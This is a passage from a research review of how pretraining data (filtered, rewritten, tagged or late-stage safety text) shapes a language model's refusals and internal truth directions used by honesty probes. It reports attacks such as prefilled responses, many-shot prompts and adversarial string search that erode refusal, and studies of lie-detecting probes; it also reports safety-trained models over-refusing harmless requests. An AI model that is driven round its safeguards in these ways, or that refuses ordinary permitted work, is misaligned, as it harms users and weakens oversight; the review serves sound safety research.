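Rewriting harmful text is meant to let a model learn from the text without learning to imitate it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the less severe cases. One original page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little context. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.

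For the most harmful documents (scores 4 and 5), they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request and explains why. They then turned these conversations into educational articles, which they call moral education. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes a response, the system can compare several continuations and discard those most likely to lead to the tag.

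The researchers tested these changes step by step with 1.7-billion-parameter models. Every model received similar safety training after pretraining, and nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the models were fine-tuned further on school mathematics problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on them can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

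| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags | about 8% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model slightly less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to harmful patterns. The next row matters more for choosing between policies, because it shows that adding rewritten documents made the model safer than the one trained on unfiltered text, even though the rewrites did not restore the original harmful passages. A model may therefore be able to learn what it needs from text that describes and explains harm.

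The later rows are harder to interpret, because refusal conversations directly teach the behaviour that the test measures. These rows show that the effect of early refusal training lasts, but not that the model has a better concept of harm. The tags were supposed to give safe and unsafe text more distinct representations, but the evidence for this is also behavioural. After the mathematics training, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests if the tags were introduced only during instruction tuning, and about 8% if they were present from pretraining. A probe on both models could show whether their representations also differ.

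When O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models with other attacks, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and attacks using prompts with many examples of bad behaviour could still succeed.

Labeling toxic text can also reduce toxic output without any rewriting. Li and colleagues compared their steered models with one whose training text had a note before each passage stating whether it was toxic. When asked for a non-toxic continuation, that model scored 19.0 for toxicity on ToxiGen, about the same as the clean model with strong steering, and its loss increased much less. But on a second set of prompts the labels hardly helped, and the model scored 30.1, compared with 31.2 for the clean model without any intervention.

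Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, went further and labelled all the pretraining text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into short segments and adds a small safety classifier's verdict after each one. If the verdict is unsafe, it includes the type of harm and the text ends there, so that the model learns to stop. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens and used the same format in its supervised fine-tuning. The model classified unsafe text more accurately than one with ordinary training and was harder to manipulate than the *Safety Pretraining* model.

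This method also changes post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. The model may classify better because it has a more usable concept of safety, or because its constant practice at writing verdicts linked an existing concept more closely to the output.

Their other experiment raises a problem for both filtering and rewriting. They built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. The models were allowed to explain that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but were not supposed to name a drug when asked how to cause heart failure. The researchers removed every sentence in the training text that went in this forbidden direction, from a harmful outcome to its cause.

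The models still inferred the forbidden answers. When an attacker wrote the first words of the response, the filtered model gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, rising to 43.2% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Rewriting the forbidden sentences with an explicit warning led to higher rates, 43.0% before the fine-tuning and 62.0% after, probably because a warning leaves the dangerous fact in the text. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model trained with safety verdicts gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 2.2% after, and its accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%.

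Friedrich and colleagues found something similar with images. A model trained without the images that the classifier had flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the test prompts. The figure was 13.6% when they removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged. The model presumably combined harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

Adding falsified versions of dangerous information doesn't seem to help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology documents with deliberate errors and added the results to the later part of training, but this didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the weapons-related questions, perhaps because even false biology helped the models guess the answers.

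Some methods find the toxic passages in a document and rewrite only those. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detoxification for LLM* and found that models trained on the rewritten documents produced less toxic text. They did not examine whether the models could still recognize toxicity.

### Which text a model can do without

O'Brien and colleagues offer what they describe as a speculative explanation for why removing text helps in some experiments and backfires in others. They suggest that a filter can keep a model from acquiring scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, and a model may need to understand such behaviour to avoid it.

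Rathi and Radford's experiment supports this claim most directly, since the same models lost their medical knowledge and became easier to train to refuse medical questions. The toxicity studies support the other half of the claim. Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, and their toxicity was harder to suppress in Li and colleagues' experiments. Maini and colleagues' result for the safest documents is consistent with this, although the difference was only five percentage points.

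The results for rewritten text suggest the explanation needs some adjustment. Maini and colleagues' models became safer after training on rewritten accounts of harmful events, so the original abusive text was apparently unnecessary. Training may only require enough text that makes clear what is harmful and why. Longpre and colleagues' results for books would fit this too, since a novel can show cruelty along with its consequences.

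The artificial drug world conflicts more seriously with the idea that dangerous knowledge comes from a small part of the data, because its dangerous answers followed from ordinary medical facts and only a broad filter removed them. Dangerous answers that follow from ordinary facts might also help explain why Anthropic's filter left two-thirds of the model's above-chance score intact. But the two large filtering studies used different models, filters and questions, so their results can't show whether it does.

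These conclusions rely on comparisons between studies. No published experiment appears to have removed know-how and examples of harm separately from the same mixture, kept the total amount of text constant, and then measured the model's concept of harm. Part of this work could be done without new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could train a harm probe on each model and test it on requests about biological weapons and on unrelated dangers. If the filtered model's probe did worse only on biological weapons, the filter would have damaged the model's concept of harm only for that topic. Researchers could then give both models the same refusal training to see whether the damage matters.

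For now, a developer should avoid treating "harmful text" as a single category. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter would remove a laboratory protocol, but it would also remove an article explaining why publishing the protocol is dangerous, if that article contained two of the listed terms. A filter for a forum domain could instead remove detailed instructions, rewrite or label abuse, and keep threads in which people explain why they won't help. The developer should also replace the removed tokens with other text from the same forum, to keep the forum's share of the mixture constant.

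## Refusal: what pretraining supplies and when safety text must arrive

Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, with example dialogues in which an assistant turns down harmful requests. How well this works depends partly on the base model, and therefore on the pretraining data mixture. The order of the pretraining text also seems to matter. Two models can refuse harmful requests equally often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but one can then become much less likely to refuse than the other in the next stage because their pretraining ended with different text.

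### What the base model contributes

Reblitz-Richardson followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through 25 checkpoints of pretraining and post-training. He used three collections of short texts about right and wrong: stories about everyday actions, fables, and simple statements about what people do. For each collection, he computed the direction in activation space from morally neutral texts to moral ones. He calls the small region spanned by these three directions the moral subspace.

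This subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to the finished base model's subspace was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning barely moved it further.

In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the base model had a stable way of distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but post-training built most of the refusal direction separately. The study computed the refusal direction in the chat model at the token just before the reply, then computed a corresponding direction in the base model from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the two was only 0.155, about twice what unrelated directions would give. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final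 form, but its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found similarly that in released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, a working refusal direction was present from SFT onward but not in the base model.

The refusal direction in Olmo 3 is also largely independent of the model's moral judgment. Removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed moral judgment scores by only about two percentage points. Reblitz-Richardson then used 42 pairs of matched requests, such as asking for help embezzling from an employer and asking for help handling the employer's money honestly. He copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how far the model's refusal and moral judgment signals moved, compared with copying all the activations. Copying 16 moral directions produced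 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, so the other moral directions seem to add little. With 42 pairs, the gap between judgment and refusal is uncertain, and a confidence interval for a closely related comparison includes zero.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test gave 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgment, so refusal in this model seems to depend on a much broader set of moral content. Llama and Olmo differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to their data mixtures. But the difference means that a change in the mixture could damage refusal in one model by weakening a narrow concept of harm, and in another by weakening moral concepts more generally.

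These results show that a moral representation can persist through training, but not that it persists when the mixture changes. Reblitz-Richardson's probe scored 100% throughout, so it could not have registered a decline. He also followed only one model. Olmo 3's mixture did change between its pretraining stages, but isolating the effect of that change would require a parallel model trained without it.

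Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, attributed more of refusal to the base model. They compared refusal directions from chat models with the activations of the corresponding base models and found high cosine similarity on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training repurposes a direction the base model already has.

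Both findings can be right, because a direction can separate two groups well even when it is far from parallel to the line between their averages. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart in a base model. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.155 to the line between them, the averages are only 1.55 units apart. If individual requests have a standard deviation of 0.5 units along that direction, the averages are still about three standard deviations apart, and a probe would rarely confuse the groups. This is plausible for Olmo 3 because the chat model's activations vary very little along its refusal direction, although Reblitz-Richardson did not report the variation in the base model. He also measured the base model at a formatting token from chat dialogues, while Arditi and colleagues gave base models only the request.

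Other evidence suggests that base models contain some of what refusal needs. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which base models refused some harmful instructions without safety training, and a refusal direction from the chat version also worked in the base version. Pretraining can supply more of the behaviour if the developer puts it in the text. When Li and colleagues added safety verdicts throughout the pretraining data, two versions of the model gave harmful completions to 2.9% and 1.0% of test prompts before any fine-tuning, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model.

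### Starting safety data partway through pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, tested when to add safety data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and, in half the experiments, warning tags. One model trained on a mixture that included safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of their tokens, then switched to the mixture, and a fourth never switched. All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusal.

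| Safety data starts | Tokens before the start | Tokens after the start | Average on seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0% | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| At 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| At 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The safety data did not obviously harm the models' abilities. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the models that switched early did about twice as well as the others. The rewritten documents may have kept facts that a model trained only on safe documents never encountered.

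The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, both as base models and after instruction tuning. The base model that never saw safety data was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best.

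When the system instead used the tags to discard risky continuations, the model that had safety data from the beginning was safest at all three stages. The exception was a test in which an attacker uses a computer to search for a string of text that makes the model comply. In that test, starting safety data at 20% or 60% gave the best protection with tag-guided generation, and the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

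Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web documents, using the activations at each document's last token. Introducing safety text earlier in pretraining made the two groups easier to separate. The improvement was slight without tags and larger with them, and the model trained with tags from the beginning had the highest AUC. The pattern was similar in the first, middle and last layers.

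This is one of the few direct measurements of how a pretraining choice affects a representation of harm, but it doesn't isolate timing, because models that start earlier also train on more safety data. The model that switched at 20% trained on twice as much of the new mixture as the one that switched at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That is a fair defence of the results with ordinary sampling, where a start at 20% or 60% could beat a start at 0%. It doesn't apply to the probe results, where ranking the models by starting time gives the same order as ranking them by amount of safety data.

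The tags mark harmful documents, which are also what the probe has to identify. A model that has to predict when a tag will appear must therefore carry something close to the probe's answer in its activations, especially in the last layer, where it makes its predictions. The larger gain with tags shows that the models learned the tags, but it may not mean that they learned a better general concept of harm. The slight gain without tags is more relevant to a developer who changes only the ordinary text.

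Easier separation also didn't guarantee safer behaviour. Models given safety data from the start of pretraining (0%) had the best probe results, but they were not the safest with ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety data may teach shallow rules if it arrives before the model has learned the basics of language and the world.

### The last text before post-training

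Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, held the amount of text constant and looked only at the end of pretraining. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint that had trained on about 49 billion tokens and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

- educational web pages, which served as the baseline;
- web pages chosen by a different quality filter;
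- discussions of how AI models should behave, with surveys of people's values;
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts;
- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text.

All six then went through the same post-training. The SFT data included refusals of harmful requests, and the DPO preference data rewarded generally helpful answers.

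After SFT, the web and safety models were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The difference appeared during DPO. Lu and colleagues measured it as refusal erosion, the drop in refusal of harmful requests between the SFT checkpoint and the end of later post-training:

E = R(after SFT) − R(after later post-training),

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. They averaged R over three sets of harmful requests, after removing test prompts that also appeared in the safety text. The table includes a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to post-training.

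| | No extra text | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after SFT | 87.6% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Refusal after DPO | 49.8% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| Refusal erosion | 37.8 points | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

DPO lowered the web model's refusal rate by 32.2 points, from 89.5% to 57.3%. The safety model started slightly lower but lost only 24.0 points, so the safety text reduced the loss by 8.2 points. DPO removed 36% of the web model's refusals and 27% of the safety model's. A developer who compared the two models only after SFT would probably have picked the web model.

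The effect varied widely across the tests in this average. The safety text protected 3.3 points on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, and 5.2 points on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it protected 16.2 points. XSTest therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the overall effect.

Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of ten stock phrases near the beginning. This method can miss a polite refusal, or mistake an answer that opens with an apology and then complies for a refusal. However, a trained classifier gave the same label for 97% to 99% of responses, and the measured protection was nearly the same with either method.

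Each result is an average of three runs, but these repeated only SFT, DPO and the tests, so the stated errors don't cover chance differences in the last stretch of pretraining. Lu and colleagues partly made up for this by training another model on a single pass through the safety collection. The original model saw the collection 2.3 times because it had only 219 million tokens. The single-pass model had most of the same protection.

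### Which text protected refusal

The second web source and the mathematical text gave no protection. The discussions of AI behaviour helped a little on AdvBench and XSTest but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. They contained more explicit refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", than the safety text did, so copying these phrases probably does not explain the safety model's advantage. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusal is harder to erode when the training text works through harmful scenarios and explains what is wrong with an answer. This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that rewritten accounts of harm made models safer, but neither group isolated the effect of the explanations.

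The synthetic educational text complicates this account because it had nothing to do with safety, yet it protected refusal strongly on XSTest and somewhat on BeaverTails. After DPO, the model trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety model in overall refusal (p = 0.59). With three runs per model, that is weak evidence that no difference exists. Still, the result weakens the claim that only safety text can protect refusal. Clear explanatory prose might provide part of the protection.

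Lu and colleagues tested whether order matters by training two more models on the same billion tokens, half of them safety text and half filtered web text. One model saw the safety text last and the other first.

| Refusal erosion | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

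The model trained on the safety text first lost 15 points more than the one trained on it last, and did no better than models trained without any safety text. This comparison is the clearest evidence on timing because both models received the same documents in the same amounts. Training on another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text removed the benefit.

### How far the result carries

Like DPO, reinforcement learning can erode refusal. Lu and colleagues also trained the web and safety models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to greatest common divisor problems. Both models reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web model and 6.1 in the safety model. With a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Neither task involves harmful requests, so the erosion was a side effect.

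The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, after about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Refusal rates fell by 25.3 points during DPO in the model that saw web text last, and by 10.5 points in the model that saw safety text last. The Pythia models were less well matched after SFT, when the web model refused 84.3% of the time and the safety model 79.6%, but the safety model overtook the web model during DPO and finished about ten points ahead. The pattern also held when the preference data came from votes by users of a public chatbot site, although the declines were much smaller, at 9.1 points for the web model and 6.8 for the safety model.

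The effect was weaker in models with more pretraining. After 49 billion tokens, the final 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of the earlier training and protected 9.1 points of refusal. (This figure is higher than 8.2 because it includes the overlapping test prompts.) When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, the same amount of text equalled about 0.1% and protected 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens, it equalled about 0.01% and protected roughly 0.5 points.

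Lu and colleagues attribute the fading to the shrinking relative size of the final text. They support this with a second test at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect but 5 million had almost none. But the more mature model also had less erosion to prevent. With web text last, the 4-trillion-token model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with 57% for the early one, so safety text could have prevented a loss of at most about 15 points. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

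Safety text also preserved unwanted refusals. On a set of harmless or borderline requests that tend to trigger refusals, the web model's refusal rate fell 13.5 points more during DPO than the safety model's. On toxic requests from the same benchmark, the difference was 11.3 points. The safety model kept more of a general tendency to refuse, but was no better at refusing only the right requests. Classifier scores for the harmfulness of responses showed at most a weak difference between the two models. The safety model also scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

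Safety text may not always make a model refuse more harmless requests. In the Pythia experiment, both models refused about 38% of the harmless and borderline requests. With a lower DPO learning rate, the OLMo-2 models also refused at nearly equal rates, 50.4% and 51.4%. But other models trained on safety text have refused harmless requests. Li and colleagues found that the model from Maini and colleagues refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for diapers.

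The evidence for the effect is almost entirely behavioural. Lu and colleagues compared the models' internals only once, using a single run of each. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety models by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety model didn't keep its refusals simply by changing less. Its activations also shifted about as much as the web model's, and a projection onto the refusal direction did not clearly separate the two. A probe on the SFT checkpoints might therefore miss the difference too, although a single run with one method can't rule out a change elsewhere in the activations.

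They also looked for effects on flattery and the values the models expressed. The apparent differences reversed or disappeared when they scored the answers another way, so there is no sign that the last stretch of text changed the models' values more broadly.

### Early exposure and late exposure

Research on other kinds of data seems to favour early exposure. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) studied music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each. Some 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the specialist text only in fine-tuning. Others were also trained on it throughout 200 billion tokens of pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of the mixture. After fine-tuning, the models with early exposure predicted held-out specialist text 0.8% to 2.0% better and had lost less general knowledge.

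*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect much like refusal erosion. The researchers pretrained small models on different amounts of music text, trained all of them on music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Before the chemistry stage, the models were almost equally good at predicting music text. Afterwards, those that had seen more of it in pretraining had forgotten less. When the researchers held the total amount of music text constant, saving all of it for post-training gave the best results before the chemistry stage, but dividing it between pretraining and post-training gave the best results afterwards.

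Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified network with two linear layers. Suppose a feature helps only with the specialist text, and its strength in that text is β. Its strength in ordinary pretraining text is zero, so a network trained only on ordinary text never learns it. If specialist text makes up a share α of the mixture, the feature's strength becomes αβ, and the network learns it once αβ passes a threshold. With a strength of 10 and a threshold of 0.1, any share above 1% is enough.

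Post-training can then build on this specialist feature, which survives later fine-tuning because the new data doesn't activate it. A network without the feature has to adapt features that it also uses for other text, and later fine-tuning overwrites those. Safety text could similarly protect refusal by giving the model features specific to harmful requests. But real networks are not linear, and Feng and colleagues measured only prediction loss and did not test preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

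These studies don't contradict the finding that safety text has to come last. Baek and colleagues and Feng and colleagues included specialist text throughout pretraining, and Sam and colleagues kept safety data in until the end once they had introduced it. Only Lu and colleagues tested text that appeared and then stopped, and its benefit disappeared. All four studies therefore fit the idea that the relevant text should still be present when pretraining ends, whether or not it was there from the beginning. The language-switching behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted also weakened as training continued on clean text.

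How early to start adding safety text may depend on how much of it is available. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, a collection of 30 million tokens worked better when it entered the mixture only for the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining. At a 1% share, a model sees that collection about 67 times over 200 billion tokens, but only about seven times over the last 20 billion. Too much repetition led the models to memorize the text instead of learning from it. Good safety text is fairly scarce, so a developer with a small collection may do better to save it for late in pretraining.

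### Changing a late-stage mixture

Developers often revise the last stages of pretraining, usually to improve mathematics, code or the handling of long documents. If a developer adds a final stage of code after a midtraining mixture that includes safety text, the model may refuse as many harmful requests after SFT as it did before the change. But Lu and colleagues' order experiment suggests that its refusals could erode faster in the stages after SFT. Keeping some safety text in the new final stage would be a sensible precaution, although nobody has tested how small a share is enough when it is mixed with code.

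The amount of safety text needed for a large model is uncertain. Olmo 3's main mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, so 500 million tokens would be less than 0.01% of it, a level at which Lu and colleagues found almost no effect. To reach 0.1%, a developer would need about 6 billion tokens of safety text, or 27 passes through Lu and colleagues' collection, and that much repetition could cause other problems.

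Less safety text may be enough if it comes in a dedicated stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added a safety stage to Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters before post-training. The models continued to resist harmful requests after SFT on general data with no safety prompts, and they finished reinforcement learning safer and more useful than models without the extra stage. These experiments started from established models rather than an early checkpoint, so the fading in Lu and colleagues' results may not apply generally.

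Refusal after SFT is therefore a poor basis for approving a new pretraining mixture. The developer has to continue the comparison through all of post-training, using the same data and methods for the old and new models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three model families and found that the training method changes how a model computes refusal. If a developer changes the mixture and the post-training method together, either could cause a difference in refusal.

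The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a lower erosion figure may only mean that the model refuses more requests of both kinds. Developers should also recompute any stored refusal direction after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson's results give little reason to expect that a direction computed in the base model will still work afterwards, even when the model's broader moral representation has hardly changed.

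If refusal does erode more with the new mixture, a developer may be able to fix it more cheaply by adding examples to the later stages of post-training than by changing the pretraining text again. The examples would include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones that sound alarming. They would target the problem directly, whereas neither the preference data nor the arithmetic rewards in Lu and colleagues' experiments were designed to preserve refusal. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this would remove the difference between the web and safety models, but a developer could test it without repeating any pretraining.

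## Honesty probes: how training text gives rise to truth directions

An honesty probe can only use distinctions that the model already makes internally, so a developer who changes the pretraining mixture needs to know where those distinctions come from. One explanation is that false statements tend to appear together in the same documents, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. If so, filtering out unreliable text could weaken the model's internal distinction between true and false.

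### Truth and deception

An honesty probe is a classifier that predicts either whether a statement is true (a truth probe) or whether the model is lying (a deception probe). *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) uses the definition from the Liars' Bench benchmark, under which a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

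A truth probe may miss a popular misconception that a model repeats from its training data, which is an error but not a lie. It may also miss a model answering "I do not know" to a question it can answer, which is a lie even though the reply contains no false statement about the subject.

A probe does not necessarily detect what its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. One trained on standalone factual statements could perform poorly when the statements appeared in a chat. Overseers usually want to detect deception, but researchers know more about how training text produces representations of truth.

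### Why false statements help a model predict text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements are more likely to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, if a web page calls the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can give a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

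They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as having happened or not. Of the 71,274 events labelled with certainty, 2.1% had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would consist of two events that hadn't happened. The actual figure was 0.09%. So if one event in an article didn't happen, the chance that another event in it also didn't happen is about 4.3%, rather than 2.1%.

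This support is weaker than it sounds, because the labels don't record whether the article is accurate. "The two companies did not merge" describes an event that didn't happen, but the sentence may well be true. The figures show that denials cluster in news articles. Misinformation may cluster more strongly, since some websites publish a lot of it, but this corpus can't show that.

To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on four-token sequences, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. The sequences have no style or tone, so a wrong first attribute is the only sign that a sequence is false.

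Comparing two models that both store all the facts shows the size of the incentive. One ignores the first attribute when it predicts the second. With A possible attributes, its best prediction gives the correct one a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. The other model uses the first attribute to determine whether the sequence is true. It then predicts the second attribute perfectly in true sequences and assigns equal probability to all A attributes in false ones, for an average loss of (1 − ρ) log₂ A bits.

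When A is large, a random attribute is almost never the correct one, so the second attribute reveals whether the sequence was true. The uncertainty about that attribute is therefore the uncertainty about whether the sequence is true, plus whatever uncertainty remains once that is known:

loss when ignoring truth = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A,

where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ. Subtracting the loss of the model that tracks truth leaves a gain of H(ρ).

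| Share of true sequences | Gain from tracking truth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

By this calculation, a filter that cuts false documents from 10% of a mixture to 1% removes 83% of the incentive to track truth.

In real text, style can also reduce the incentive to check facts. Suppose a forum supplies 20% of a mixture's documents, half of the forum's documents are false, and all other documents are true. Overall, 90% of documents are true, as in the second row of the table. But a model that recognizes the forum's style can already identify the other documents as true. Checking facts gains it 1 bit per forum document and nothing elsewhere, an average of 0.2 bits per document instead of 0.47. If the developer cuts the forum to 5% of the mixture, the average falls to 0.05 bits. If every forum document were false, the model could identify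 false documents by style alone, and a probe trained on its activations might detect the forum's style instead of falsehood.

### How the direction forms

In the main synthetic experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on 512 subjects, with 99% true sequences. The models first memorized the facts, and within 1,000 batches they predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false sequences. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the models began to assign the correct attribute a lower probability when the first attribute was wrong, which lowered their loss. This order makes sense because a model has to learn the right attribute before it can detect a wrong one.

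The separation depended on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. This model adds a component for the attribute it predicts and subtracts one for the attribute in the text, and it does much the same for the subjects. In a true sequence these components cancel, leaving a shorter vector, and rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

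With every coefficient in the simplified model set to 1, the squared length of the activations at the first attribute is 2 in a true sequence and 3 in a false one. One component of the activations, which marks the token's position, equals 1 in both. Normalization divides it by the length of the activations, so it becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, in the true sequence and 1/√3, or 0.58, in the false one. A probe can then separate the two with a threshold of 0.65. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate them before normalization. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its next prediction after a true statement.

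### Whether a truth direction needs false text

If every training sequence is true, tracking truth doesn't help the model, so the entropy calculation gives no reason for a truth direction to form. One still formed in the simplest model, and it separated true sequences from false ones even though the model had never seen a false one. That model's fixed attention pattern always mixed information from all the earlier tokens. The model came to compare expected and actual attributes as a by-product of learning the facts.

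When the researchers let the model learn where to attend, the truth direction no longer formed from true text alone. In such text, the earlier subject and attribute did not help predict the next attribute, so the model learned not to attend to them. The direction did form when as little as 0.1% of the sequences were false, though it took longer when the share of false sequences was smaller.

The number of false examples may matter more than their share. With 1% false sequences, the model had trained on about 9,600 of them when the truth direction appeared, whereas with 0.1% it trained on only about 6,400 in the whole run. If real models are similar, a filter that leaves 1% false text in a trillion-token corpus leaves 10 billion tokens of it, which is probably enough for a truth direction to form.

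But each of the 512 subjects appeared thousands of times in the synthetic models' training. Many facts in real text are much rarer, and some would fall below the exposure thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for linear structure. Cutting a domain could therefore damage a truth probe by removing true statements. For example, if a developer removes most medical text, the model may not learn enough medicine to distinguish false medical claims from true ones.

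In these experiments, "truth" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so a misconception that people repeat more often than they correct could fall on the true side of the direction. If a new pretraining mixture gives more weight to a source that repeats the misconception, a truth probe may start to classify it as true, and testing the probe on facts about cities would not reveal the change.

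### Evidence from natural language

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with simple English statements, such as where people work or were born. They trained transformers with 2 to 9 layers on pairs of statements. Both statements were true in 99% of the pairs and false in the rest. Again, the models memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. But each model learned only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction would cover several types.

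Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, gave the correct ending of a third statement a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false statements. The direction therefore affects the model's predictions, as the hypothesis implies, but the test can't show that clustered falsehoods in the pretraining data created the direction.

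The most detailed study of how a truth direction forms in a real model used Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints. The researchers gave each checkpoint sets of four statements in which the first three were all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the fourth correctly, and how accurately a probe classified the context as true or false from the model's activations.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
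|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
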